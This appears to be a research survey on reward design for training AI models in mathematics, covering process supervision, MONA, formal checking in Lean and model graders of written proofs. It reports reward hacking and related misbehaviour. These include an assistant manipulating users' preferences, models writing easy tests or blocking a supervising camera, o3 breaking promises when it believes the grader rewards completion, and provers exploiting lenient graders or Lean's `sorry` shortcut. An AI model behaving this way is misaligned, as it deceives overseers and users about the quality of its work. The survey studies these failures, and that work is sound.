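So far, the model has gamed a fixed judge. A model that acts over time might also influence how later actions are judged. The assistant that Uesato and colleagues describe, which gains by nudging its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, shows why judging each action separately removes the incentive. Suppose that its first action can be either a normal answer or a nudge, with these ratings:

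| First action | Rating of that action | Rating of the next action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Nudge the user | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Training on the total favours the nudge, while training each action on its own rating favours the normal answer because the nudge gets no credit for the later improvement. The assistant might still influence the user by accident, but training no longer encourages it.

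The alternative is to keep the total and penalise tampering whenever someone detects it. Uesato and colleagues object that this doesn't address subtler tampering. It is hard to tell whether a system has changed what its users want, so training would favour the kinds of influence that monitoring misses.

Process supervision, as researchers usually practise it, doesn't have this protection. The standard update credits each step with later scores as well as its own, and so does *VeriGate*. Even taking the minimum of the step scores lets a poor later score count against earlier steps. Labels made from continuations also depend on the outcome, because they score a step by whether it leads to a right answer. Removing the incentive to tamper requires a judge who scores each step before seeing its result and an update that doesn't credit earlier steps with later rewards.

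Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this combination in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action gets credit only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action is likely to be later. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA avoided this because passing the tests no longer earned credit for the step that wrote them. In a simple simulated world, MONA also kept an agent from learning to block the camera used to supervise it, as it did under ordinary training.

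These are small tasks built to contain a known trick, so they show that the mechanism works but not how much it would reduce performance on other tasks. *MONA* also can't stop a model from fooling the overseer with a single action.

The main limit of process supervision is that the judge has to recognise a good step without seeing its result. In chip design, an example from Uesato and colleagues, anyone can reward a layout for using less power and space, but judging each placement takes detailed expert knowledge, and a judge who lacks it will reject good moves that look strange. Process supervision can therefore match outcome rewards only where people, perhaps with help from other models, understand the work well enough. Mathematics again suits it, because a reader can often check a step before knowing where it leads.

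### Do models learn to seek reward itself?

A model might learn many separate tricks, or one general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call a model with the general habit a reward-seeker. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards doing the task, it behaves identically to a model whose goal is to do the task.

Their test separates the two by changing what the model believes:

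1. Generate thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing what different parties prefer.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents that reverse these preferences.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The task made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The table shows how often versions of o3 from early and late in the training run broke the promise.

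| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty was rewarded and mostly broke its promise otherwise. The researchers found a similar trend on 14 programming evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and the law, while its choices among those three changed much less. The researchers had first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party.

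Training that rewards specific ways of cheating may make a model more inclined to follow the grader's preferences in general. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had already learned to game tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 result comes from one training run, and the trend varied across the programming tasks. The result may also not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to develop the behavior, or something in o3's training may have encouraged it.

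Recent theory offers a reason why such a habit could spread without anyone rewarding it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe training with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ is a trait, $w$ is reproductive success, and bars are averages. Suppose that four samples earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and that the first three mention the grader. The covariance is 0.125 and the average reward is 0.5, so if samples are copied in proportion to reward, the share mentioning the grader rises by 0.25, from 75% to 100%. The reward never depended on the trait. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

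Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore whether more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in only one of a hundred environments is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can raise the score in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

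Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Apollo Research compares step rewards with answer rewards. The argument about variety could apply to both kinds of reward, since a model can also learn what a PRM scores highly. Training on step scores might then produce a model that aims for high PRM scores even when no later reward depends on them.

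## What changes when a formal proof checker gives the reward?

A proof written in Lean earns a reward only if every step is valid, so a model can't earn one by luck the way the face-mask solution did. This removes much of the difference between rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps. But a person or a model has to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, which creates a new weak point because Lean can't check whether the translation is right.

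### How Lean checks a small proof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, use a tiny theorem as an example: for any statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, so is "Q and P". The usual way to prove this in Lean is to write commands called tactics. Each tactic must replace the current goals with new ones that would be enough to establish the old ones, and the proof passes only if no goals remain. One proof, written out in small steps, has four tactics:

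| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `intro P Q h` | Assumes "P and Q" and names this assumption h | "Q and P" |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal into its two halves | Q, and then P |
| `exact h.2` | Proves Q with the second half of h | P |
| `exact h.1` | Proves P with the first half of h | None |

If the third line were `exact h.1`, Lean would report an error, because `h.1` is a proof of P and the goal at that point is Q. A proof that stopped after the third line would also fail, because P would still be unproved.

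Tactics are programs that together build a complete formal argument, called a proof term. A separate program, the kernel, then checks that term, so a bug in a tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted unless the kernel also has a fault.

### One reward for the whole proof

Training with Lean usually uses the same kind of reward as training on final answers, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the theorem by Wen and colleagues, $\beta$ is the chance that unsound reasoning earns the reward. When only the final answer is checked, $\beta$ can get close to 1 on problems a model has mastered. For a formal proof, $\beta$ is zero as long as the kernel works, because a proof that contains an invalid step can't pass, so training never reinforces such a step.

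A failed proof is a much less informative training signal than a passing one, because GRPO penalises the valid tactics along with the faulty one. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used Lean's error reports to tell them apart. Every tactic in a passing proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The training program subtracts the group's pass rate from each score and adds the result to the usual credit, but only on the first token of each tactic, which normally names the tactic.

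If one proof in four passes, the extra credit is +0.75 for tactics in that proof, −0.30 for valid tactics in the failed proofs, and −0.35 for tactics from the first error on. A valid tactic in a failed proof therefore still loses probability, though slightly less than an invalid one. This is partly reasonable, since a valid tactic may not help finish the proof.

Kim and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter prover with different rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems it proved within 64 attempts on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics.

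| Reward | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Both, with one score for all tactics in failed proofs | 58.7 | 18.1 |

Adding tactic scores to the whole-proof reward raised the miniF2F score by 1.3 points, or about three of its 244 test problems, but did not improve the ProofNet score. The version in the last row ignores where a proof went wrong, yet it kept more than half of the gain on miniF2F. Some of the benefit may therefore come from putting extra weight on the choice of tactic, and these runs are only weak evidence that locating errors helps.

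The checker's time limit also affects what a model learns. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds to check each proof, so a valid proof could fail if checking took longer. A five-second limit gave the worst results because it rejected too many proofs. Limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30 seconds, perhaps because they favoured short proofs.

### Learning from checked attempts

Expert iteration suits theorem proving because the proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) credit the approach to Polu and Sutskever (2020) in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. By 2022, Polu and colleagues had used it to train a Lean prover that solved 36.6% of the miniF2F test problems.

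AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, added a tree search and far more problems. Its 3-billion-parameter network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 examples of a Lean goal and the tactic that a person used on it. These came from Mathlib, a large library of human-written Lean proofs. The main training loop then ran as follows:

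1. Choose a formal statement and decide at random whether to try to prove or disprove it.
2. Search through sequences of tactics that the network suggests, running each tactic in Lean.
3. If the search finds a proof or disproof, add its steps to the training data. Discard failed attempts.
4. Train the network to imitate the successful tactics and to predict how many more steps each goal needs.

Step 4 is imitation, so AlphaProof learned to choose tactics much as earlier provers did through expert iteration. In each batch, 10% of the examples came from Mathlib and 90% from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs. It learned Lean's syntax and common moves from the human proofs, and most of its later skill from its own attempts. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search steps, a level earlier versions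 couldn't reach even with far more search.

The loop needed many more formal problems than people had written. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Training on them took the equivalent of about 80,000 days on a single TPU, Google's AI chip, and the translation took another 100,000.

AlphaProof could also keep learning while it worked on a hard problem. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trained on those. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved with different amounts of compute per problem.

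| Computing per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The IMO set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is an undergraduate competition. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on each. For problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues had found that models trained on final answers could guess olympiad answers without justifying them, but here a guess counted only once AlphaProof had proved it.

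DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied more on ordinary-language reasoning. Ren and colleagues had a general model, DeepSeek-V3, plan each proof in words and write the plan as a series of Lean lemmas without proofs. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove the lemmas one by one. When it couldn't prove a theorem directly but proved all of its lemmas, the researchers combined the lemma proofs and put DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning before them.

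This produced a few hundred examples. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on them and on proofs from expert iteration, then trained it with GRPO. Each update used 256 theorems with 32 attempts at each, and the main reward depended on whether Lean accepted the proof. Models had written the reasoning and Lean had checked the proofs, so people contributed mostly through the problems and pre-training.

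The finished model proved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts and 88.9% within 8,192. It did much worse on Putnam problems, proving 49 of 658. On 15 recent AIME problems, it was given the answers and proved six of them, while DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answers and got eight right by majority vote. So in early 2025, proving a known answer in Lean could still be harder than finding it in ordinary language.

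*Compile to Compress* (2026) extends the same loop by training a prover to repair its own failed proofs. The prover keeps revising its latest failure until the proof passes or the budget runs out, and the successful repairs become training examples. Repeating this matters because the prover makes different mistakes as it improves, so it has to learn new repairs. *OptProver* (2026) applies expert iteration to optimization theory and reports smaller gains after the first round. Like STaR, the loop runs short of new solutions once mostly hard problems remain.

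### What a passing proof leaves open

A proof that passes the checker establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. Hubert and colleagues had Lean experts grade their translation model on 50 IMO problems. It translated 60% correctly overall, with 81.3% correct in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics. These errors mattered little for training, because AlphaProof can still prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems by hand because the formal statements had to match the original meaning.

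Benchmarks contain such errors too. Ren and colleagues used a corrected version of miniF2F and made three more corrections. AlphaProof's miniF2F scores also come from a corrected version, so comparisons between provers on this benchmark are only approximate.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that shows how a formal translation can differ from the original problem without looking wrong. The problem asks for the maximum of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ when $x$ and $y$ are positive and $3x+4y<72$. The Lean statement says that the *least upper bound* of these values is 1,152. This is a weaker claim than the problem requires, because a least upper bound doesn't have to be reached. The difference doesn't matter here, since the value is exactly 1,152 at $x=8$ and $y=6$. But Lean defines the least upper bound of a set of real numbers as 0 if the set has no upper bound. With a different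 function, Lean could therefore accept a proof that the "maximum" is 0 when no maximum exists.

The same proof is hard to learn from. The simple idea behind it is that $3x$, $4y$ and $72-3x-4y$ always add up to 72, and the product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The Lean proof establishes the central inequality by giving six hints to a single call of `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches automatically for a combination of known inequalities. A reader can see that the inequality holds but gets little help in seeing why. AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic favours short proofs, which may encourage powerful single commands like this one.

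The idea appears only in a comment in the file, and Lean ignores comments. A model could write "there are 2 days in a day" in a comment above a correct calculation and still pass. Lean also doesn't check the reasoning that a model writes before its proof. Ren and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs often departed from the plan in its written reasoning. Early in training, they therefore penalized proofs that left out planned lemmas, which also improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. The penalty makes the proof follow the outline of the plan, but Lean still checks only the proof.

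Finally, the reward depends on the software working correctly. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal and produces only a warning, so a training program that checked only for errors would reward empty proofs. Hubert and colleagues created a more dangerous shortcut in AlphaProof's environment when they added a private axiom by which any statement follows from its own refutation. They added it so that the system could switch from proving a statement to disproving it, but such an axiom can be used to prove anything.

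They therefore ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it used only Lean's three usual axioms. This check protects against faults in the training environment, but they point out that it still depends on the kernel and those axioms being sound.

### Letting Lean choose the right answer

Most reasoning models write in ordinary language, and researchers have tried to give them some of the benefit of formal checking. *JURY-RL* uses Lean to replace the answer key. For each problem, the training program does the following:

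1. Have the policy write eight solutions, and take the most common final answer as the candidate.
2. Have a second model write up to eight Lean statements saying that this answer is correct.
3. Have a third model compare them with the original problem and select one that matches it.
4. Give a fourth model up to 16 attempts to prove the selected statement.

If a proof passes, every solution with the candidate answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. The reward covers only the answer, because a separate model writes the proof, which may have nothing in common with the policy's reasoning. The face-mask solution would still earn 1, because Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 12.

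On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the pipeline accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues trace the pipeline's wrong acceptances mainly to translation, in steps 2 and 3. The second model wrote valid Lean for 95.4% of the problems in MATH-500, but valid Lean can still have the wrong meaning. About one in eight of the statements that the third model approved did not match the problem.

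Chen and colleagues describe translation failures as conservative, since a statement that can't be written or proved earns no reward. This is true when the translation produces no usable statement, but a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning can be proved and earn a reward for a wrong answer.

The pipeline also rejects some correct answers, because the prover may not find a proof. When that happens, solutions with the most common answer get a small penalty, and among the rest, answers shared by several solutions get higher rewards than isolated ones. For example, if four solutions give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third, the rewards with the paper's settings are about −0.003, +0.086 and −0.248. This often rewards a wrong answer, because when the most common answer was wrong, about 80% of groups contained no right answer. The main use of these rewards is to keep the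 policy from settling on one answer too early. When the researchers instead rewarded the most common answer after a failed check, a 7-billion-parameter model ended up solving no AIME problems.

With the full method, that model averaged 43.9% over nine benchmarks, the same as a model trained with the real answer key. But the model trained with the key scored higher on the 2024 AIME (18.3% to 13.8%) and lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (45.1% to 50.0%). Checking added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step at first, although the added time falls as the program reuses earlier results.

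### Checking the steps of ordinary reasoning

Checking the reasoning is harder because every step must be translated, as well as the problem. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, had language models translate whole solutions into Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. This method correctly judged only 2% to 7% of solutions, while a language model that just read them correctly judged about 89%.

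Their own system reached 92% to 96%. It translates solutions into a looser formal language, and a language model can call algebra and logic programs to check each step. The final verdict comes from the model, so the system lacks the guarantee that makes Lean attractive.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, avoid much of the translation problem by working on logic puzzles whose premises come in both English and formal notation. Their method, PROOF-R1, has the model write some free analysis and then a list of structured steps. Each step states its conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on, and the rule of logic it uses. An automatic logic solver checks whether the conclusion $c$ could be false while the statements it depends on, $\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_m$, are all true:

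$$\phi_1\wedge\cdots\wedge\phi_m\wedge\neg c$$

A step is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose that all managers and all engineers have access to a building, and that Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A model might conclude that Alex has no access because Alex isn't a manager. This step fails because the solver can find a situation in which all managers have access, Alex isn't a manager and Alex still has access. A step that concludes Alex has access because Alex is an engineer passes.

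Only conclusions that pass can support later steps. A step scores 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step misuses its stated rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every check. The training program also traces the final answer back through the steps it depends on, and credits only those steps for a right answer.

The table shows results for two models on ProverQA, a set of logic problems. The last column counts steps that also apply their stated rule correctly.

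| Model | Right answers | Valid steps | Valid steps with the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B, before | 71.8% | 82.6% | 52.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, after PROOF-R1 | 89.3% | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 46.3% | 50.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after PROOF-R1 | 54.0% | 54.7% | 23.0% |

A third model, Qwen3-8B, already got nearly all answers right, so better steps could hardly raise its accuracy. Its accuracy stayed high, and 96.6% of its steps were valid, compared with 95.1% for the best competing method. On the harder problems, removing the solver's verdicts from training while still rewarding right answers lowered the share of valid steps from 93.6% to 82.5%, but answer accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 90.3%.

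PROOF-R1 checks only the structured steps, so the model may reach its answer in the free analysis before them and write a valid derivation afterwards. The method also depends on premises that already have formal versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out ambiguity and unstated background knowledge, the parts of ordinary language that are hardest to formalize.

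## Can a model grade written proofs well enough to train another?

A language model can grade a proof written in ordinary language without translating it into Lean, but it may misjudge the proof. Developers have trained strong provers on scores from such graders, and human experts have confirmed some of the provers' best proofs. But graders still accept many flawed proofs, so a prover's rising scores don't necessarily mean that its mathematics is improving.

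### Problems with no answer to match

A problem that begins "Prove that" usually has no short answer to reward. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had experts grade several reasoning models on the six proof problems of the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), within hours of the problems' release. Models that did very well on competitions with numerical answers struggled to write valid proofs.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers were also poor judges of proofs, often accepting ones with obvious logical flaws. A model that does this can't supply a useful reward for proofs.

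People can grade written proofs well enough to train a model, but they are slow, and reinforcement learning may need millions of grades. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a recent test for which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade AI solutions. The article quotes someone calling the job "kind of a painful, thankless task". The experts accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, and some proofs were borderline by that standard.

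### A grader for the grader

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek first trained a grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0.

The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the grader's is $s'$, its reward is

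$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

This reward has the same weakness as a final-answer reward. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A grader that also gives 0.5, but for an algebra mistake that isn't there, still earns the full reward.

The researchers therefore had experts rate the grader's criticisms, and trained a second grader to predict these ratings. It checks whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. The first grader's reward then became

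$$R=R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{criticism}}$$

for responses in the required format. If the second grader gives the invented algebra mistake a 0, the first grader now earns nothing for it.

The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the second grading model produced these ratings, and the first had been trained to get high ratings from it. The rise could therefore come partly from exploiting the second model's flaws, as well as from better criticism.

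### Rewarding a prover for admitting flaws

The next step was to train a prover on the grader's scores. When the researchers asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the grader easily found faults. They therefore rewarded both parts:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's score for its own proof, and $m$ is the second grader's rating of the self-assessment. The table uses $m=1$, which gives the highest possible reward for each response.

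| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A prover with a fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it acknowledges the flaw and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. Fixing the proof brings a much higher reward, which creates an incentive to find and repair faults before finishing.

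In the last row, the grader overlooks a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1. A prover that reports the flaw then earns at most 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect can earn 1.00. The scheme therefore rewards agreement with the grader, so it rewards honesty only when the grader is right.

### Retraining the grader on harder proofs

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the grader needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues produced these labels by using much more computation per proof:

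1. Have the grader analyse the proof many times.
2. Have the second grader check each analysis that reports a fault, several times over, and keep the analysis if most checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, give the proof that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, label the proof 1. Discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts.

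Repeating the analysis helps when a grader finds a flaw only some of the time. But a grader can also repeat its mistakes, like the judge that Wen and colleagues used. If it hasn't learned that a theorem requires a certain condition, it may miss the same flaw in every analysis. The prover also started each round from the grader's weights, so the two could easily share such gaps.

### Which scores came from people?

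The finished prover did extremely well in competitions, but only some of its reported scores came from human experts.

| Test | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Experts | Five of six problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | Four of six solved, partial credit on a fifth |
| Putnam 2024 | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the easier half, competitive on the harder half |
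| 91 Chinese high-school league-level problems | DeepSeek's own grader | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | DeepSeek's own grader | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. The expert results are strong evidence that the system can produce valid proofs. The comparison on the 91 league-level problems is weaker, because DeepSeek had trained its prover to satisfy that grader and the other companies had not.

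The competition results also depended on a large search. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then read the highest-scoring proof. The competition results measure the whole system, so they can't show how much the prover gained from training on proof scores.

### Adding proof rewards after answer rewards

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating that gain in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model, SU-01, in stages, first to imitate worked solutions, then with final-answer rewards, and finally with DeepSeekMath-V2 judging whole solutions as valid or invalid. The table shows its scores after each stage on AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, and on the two halves of IMO-ProofBench.

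| Stage | AnswerBench | Easier proofs | Harder proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Final-answer rewards | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Stage with proof rewards | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |

The last stage barely changed the answer score but raised the score on harder proofs by about 13 percentage points. Each of the 30 harder problems is worth seven marks, so the gain is 27 marks out of 210, or roughly four complete solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the proofs, so at least the test marks didn't come from the grader used in training.

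This is not a clean ablation, because the last stage also changed several other things:

- It added problems that ask for a proof or an open-ended argument.
- It used about 20% of training queries to have the model repair its own failed solutions.
- It replayed rare successful solutions to hard problems.
- It trained for 104 more updates, after 96 with final-answer rewards.

A matched run with these changes but only final-answer rewards might also have improved on proofs, since final-answer rewards alone had raised the harder-proof score from 14.8% to 25.2% in the previous stage. Wen and colleagues' theorem would predict such a gain if valid arguments usually lead to right answers.

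For the competitions, Li and colleagues let SU-01 repeatedly check and revise its proofs, and had three olympiad gold medallists mark the results. SU-01 scored 35 out of 42 on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO, based on the lowest of the three marks for each problem. As with DeepSeek's results, these scores include the benefit of the extra search.

Results for a smaller prover were less consistent. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, without removing the incorrect ones. They then trained it further, with GPT-OSS-20B grading its proofs against a marking scheme for each problem. Imitation raised the score on IMO-ProofBench from 20.4% to 39.5%, but the graded training raised it only to 40.0%. On ProofBench, a separate benchmark, the graded training raised the score from 33.3% to 44.9%. It also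 raised accuracy on short-answer problems from 57.5% to 67.5%, although the model hadn't trained on any such problems.

### A cheaper way to train graders

Experts' scores are the expensive part of DeepSeek's method. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost by having language models label the proofs and people check only a sample of the labels. The researchers generated proofs in many ways, such as rewriting a correct proof or hiding key steps for a model to fill in. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and only unanimous verdicts counted. If people found too many wrong labels in the sample from a batch, the researchers discarded the whole batch.

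In the 18 of 30 batches that were kept, the labels agreed with human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. The final set had 20,904 examples and took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more for labelling everything by hand.

The grader was rewarded only for the right verdict, valid or invalid, and this made training unstable. GRPO gives tokens in short responses more weight, and early in training the grader's approvals were much shorter than its rejections, which had to locate a flaw. Training therefore amplified hasty approvals. Giving every token equal weight instead led to long, repetitive responses, so the researchers mixed the two weighting rules.

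The second source of instability was incoherent reasoning. Even a random verdict is right about half the time, so rambling responses could earn rewards. Once a few had, the grader could collapse within ten updates. To prevent this, another language model screened out incoherent responses, regardless of their verdict.

On 238 proofs labelled by people, the 32-billion-parameter grader's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter grader's from 71.6% to 76.8%. But the smaller grader rejected only about 57% of the invalid proofs. Its overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 90% of the valid ones.

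With those error rates, more than half of the proofs rewarded in training could be flawed. If 30% of a prover's proofs are valid, then out of every 100 proofs this grader would accept 27 valid ones and about 30 invalid ones. Valid proofs would still earn more reward on average, so training would at first favour them. Yang and colleagues tested their graders on judging and choosing proofs but did not train a prover on the graders' scores.

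### How often graders are wrong

Larger and newer models do better, but they still disagree with experts fairly often. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six models on human-graded olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. A strict step-by-step prompt made the models reject many valid proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%.

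Assigning partial credit is harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test cases by planting errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, each with an expert grade from 0 to 7. They used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily to measure agreement with the expert grades.

| Grader | Information available | Agreement |
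|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with each other | Reference solution and marking scheme | 0.76 |
| Language models | Reference solution and marking scheme | Below 0.70 |
| Language models | Only the problem and the proof | At most 0.53 |

The last row is closest to DeepSeek's grading conditions, although DeepSeek's grader uses only three grading levels. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes a prover makes on its own.

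Most of the evidence suggests that model graders are too generous. In Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues' *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts graded proofs of university-level problems and passed 67.7% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Llama must therefore have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient, but still scored proofs up to 0.18 higher than the experts did on a scale from 0 to 1.

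Results on research mathematics vary. In *LemmaBench* (2026), people confirmed 67–83% of the proofs that a model had accepted. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which covers theoretical computer science, one of the researchers checked ten proofs accepted by at least two of three GPT-5.5 graders and found all ten correct. That is encouraging, but even if only three quarters of accepted proofs were correct, there would be about a 6% chance that all ten in such a sample were correct.

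Graders can miss flaws that they are able to find. Naik and colleagues describe two common failures. Sometimes a grader repeats the proof's faulty argument and approves it, and sometimes it fills in a missing step itself and doesn't count the gap as an error. One of their prompts uses the second habit by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. One small model's balanced accuracy on ProofBench rose from 75.5% to 85.2% when 12 judgments from varied prompts were combined and a proof was accepted only if at least eight approved it.

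Training a grader may also teach it more about style than mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on human verdicts. On a set of difficult proofs, the share of its approvals that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. But when it graded solutions to short-answer problems, half of them with wrong answers, the share of its approvals that went to right answers rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%.

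The researchers suggest that the grader had learned to spot missing justifications and become better calibrated, without getting much better at checking the mathematics. They also found that a grader can score well on benchmarks by relying on superficial cues. On one test set, a rule that rejected the proof whenever the problem contained the word "triangle", and otherwise accepted it only if it contained a line of three hyphens, was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

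### Can graders keep up with the provers they train?

A grader's average accuracy doesn't determine whether a prover can exploit it. As with PRM scores, adding the same bonus to every proof has no effect on GRPO training. *MathNet* (2026) found that model graders gave GPT-5 an average of 87.1% while experts gave it 76.8%, but the graders ranked different models in roughly the same order as the experts. For training, the grader must correctly rank one prover's attempts at the same problem, which is harder than ranking different models.

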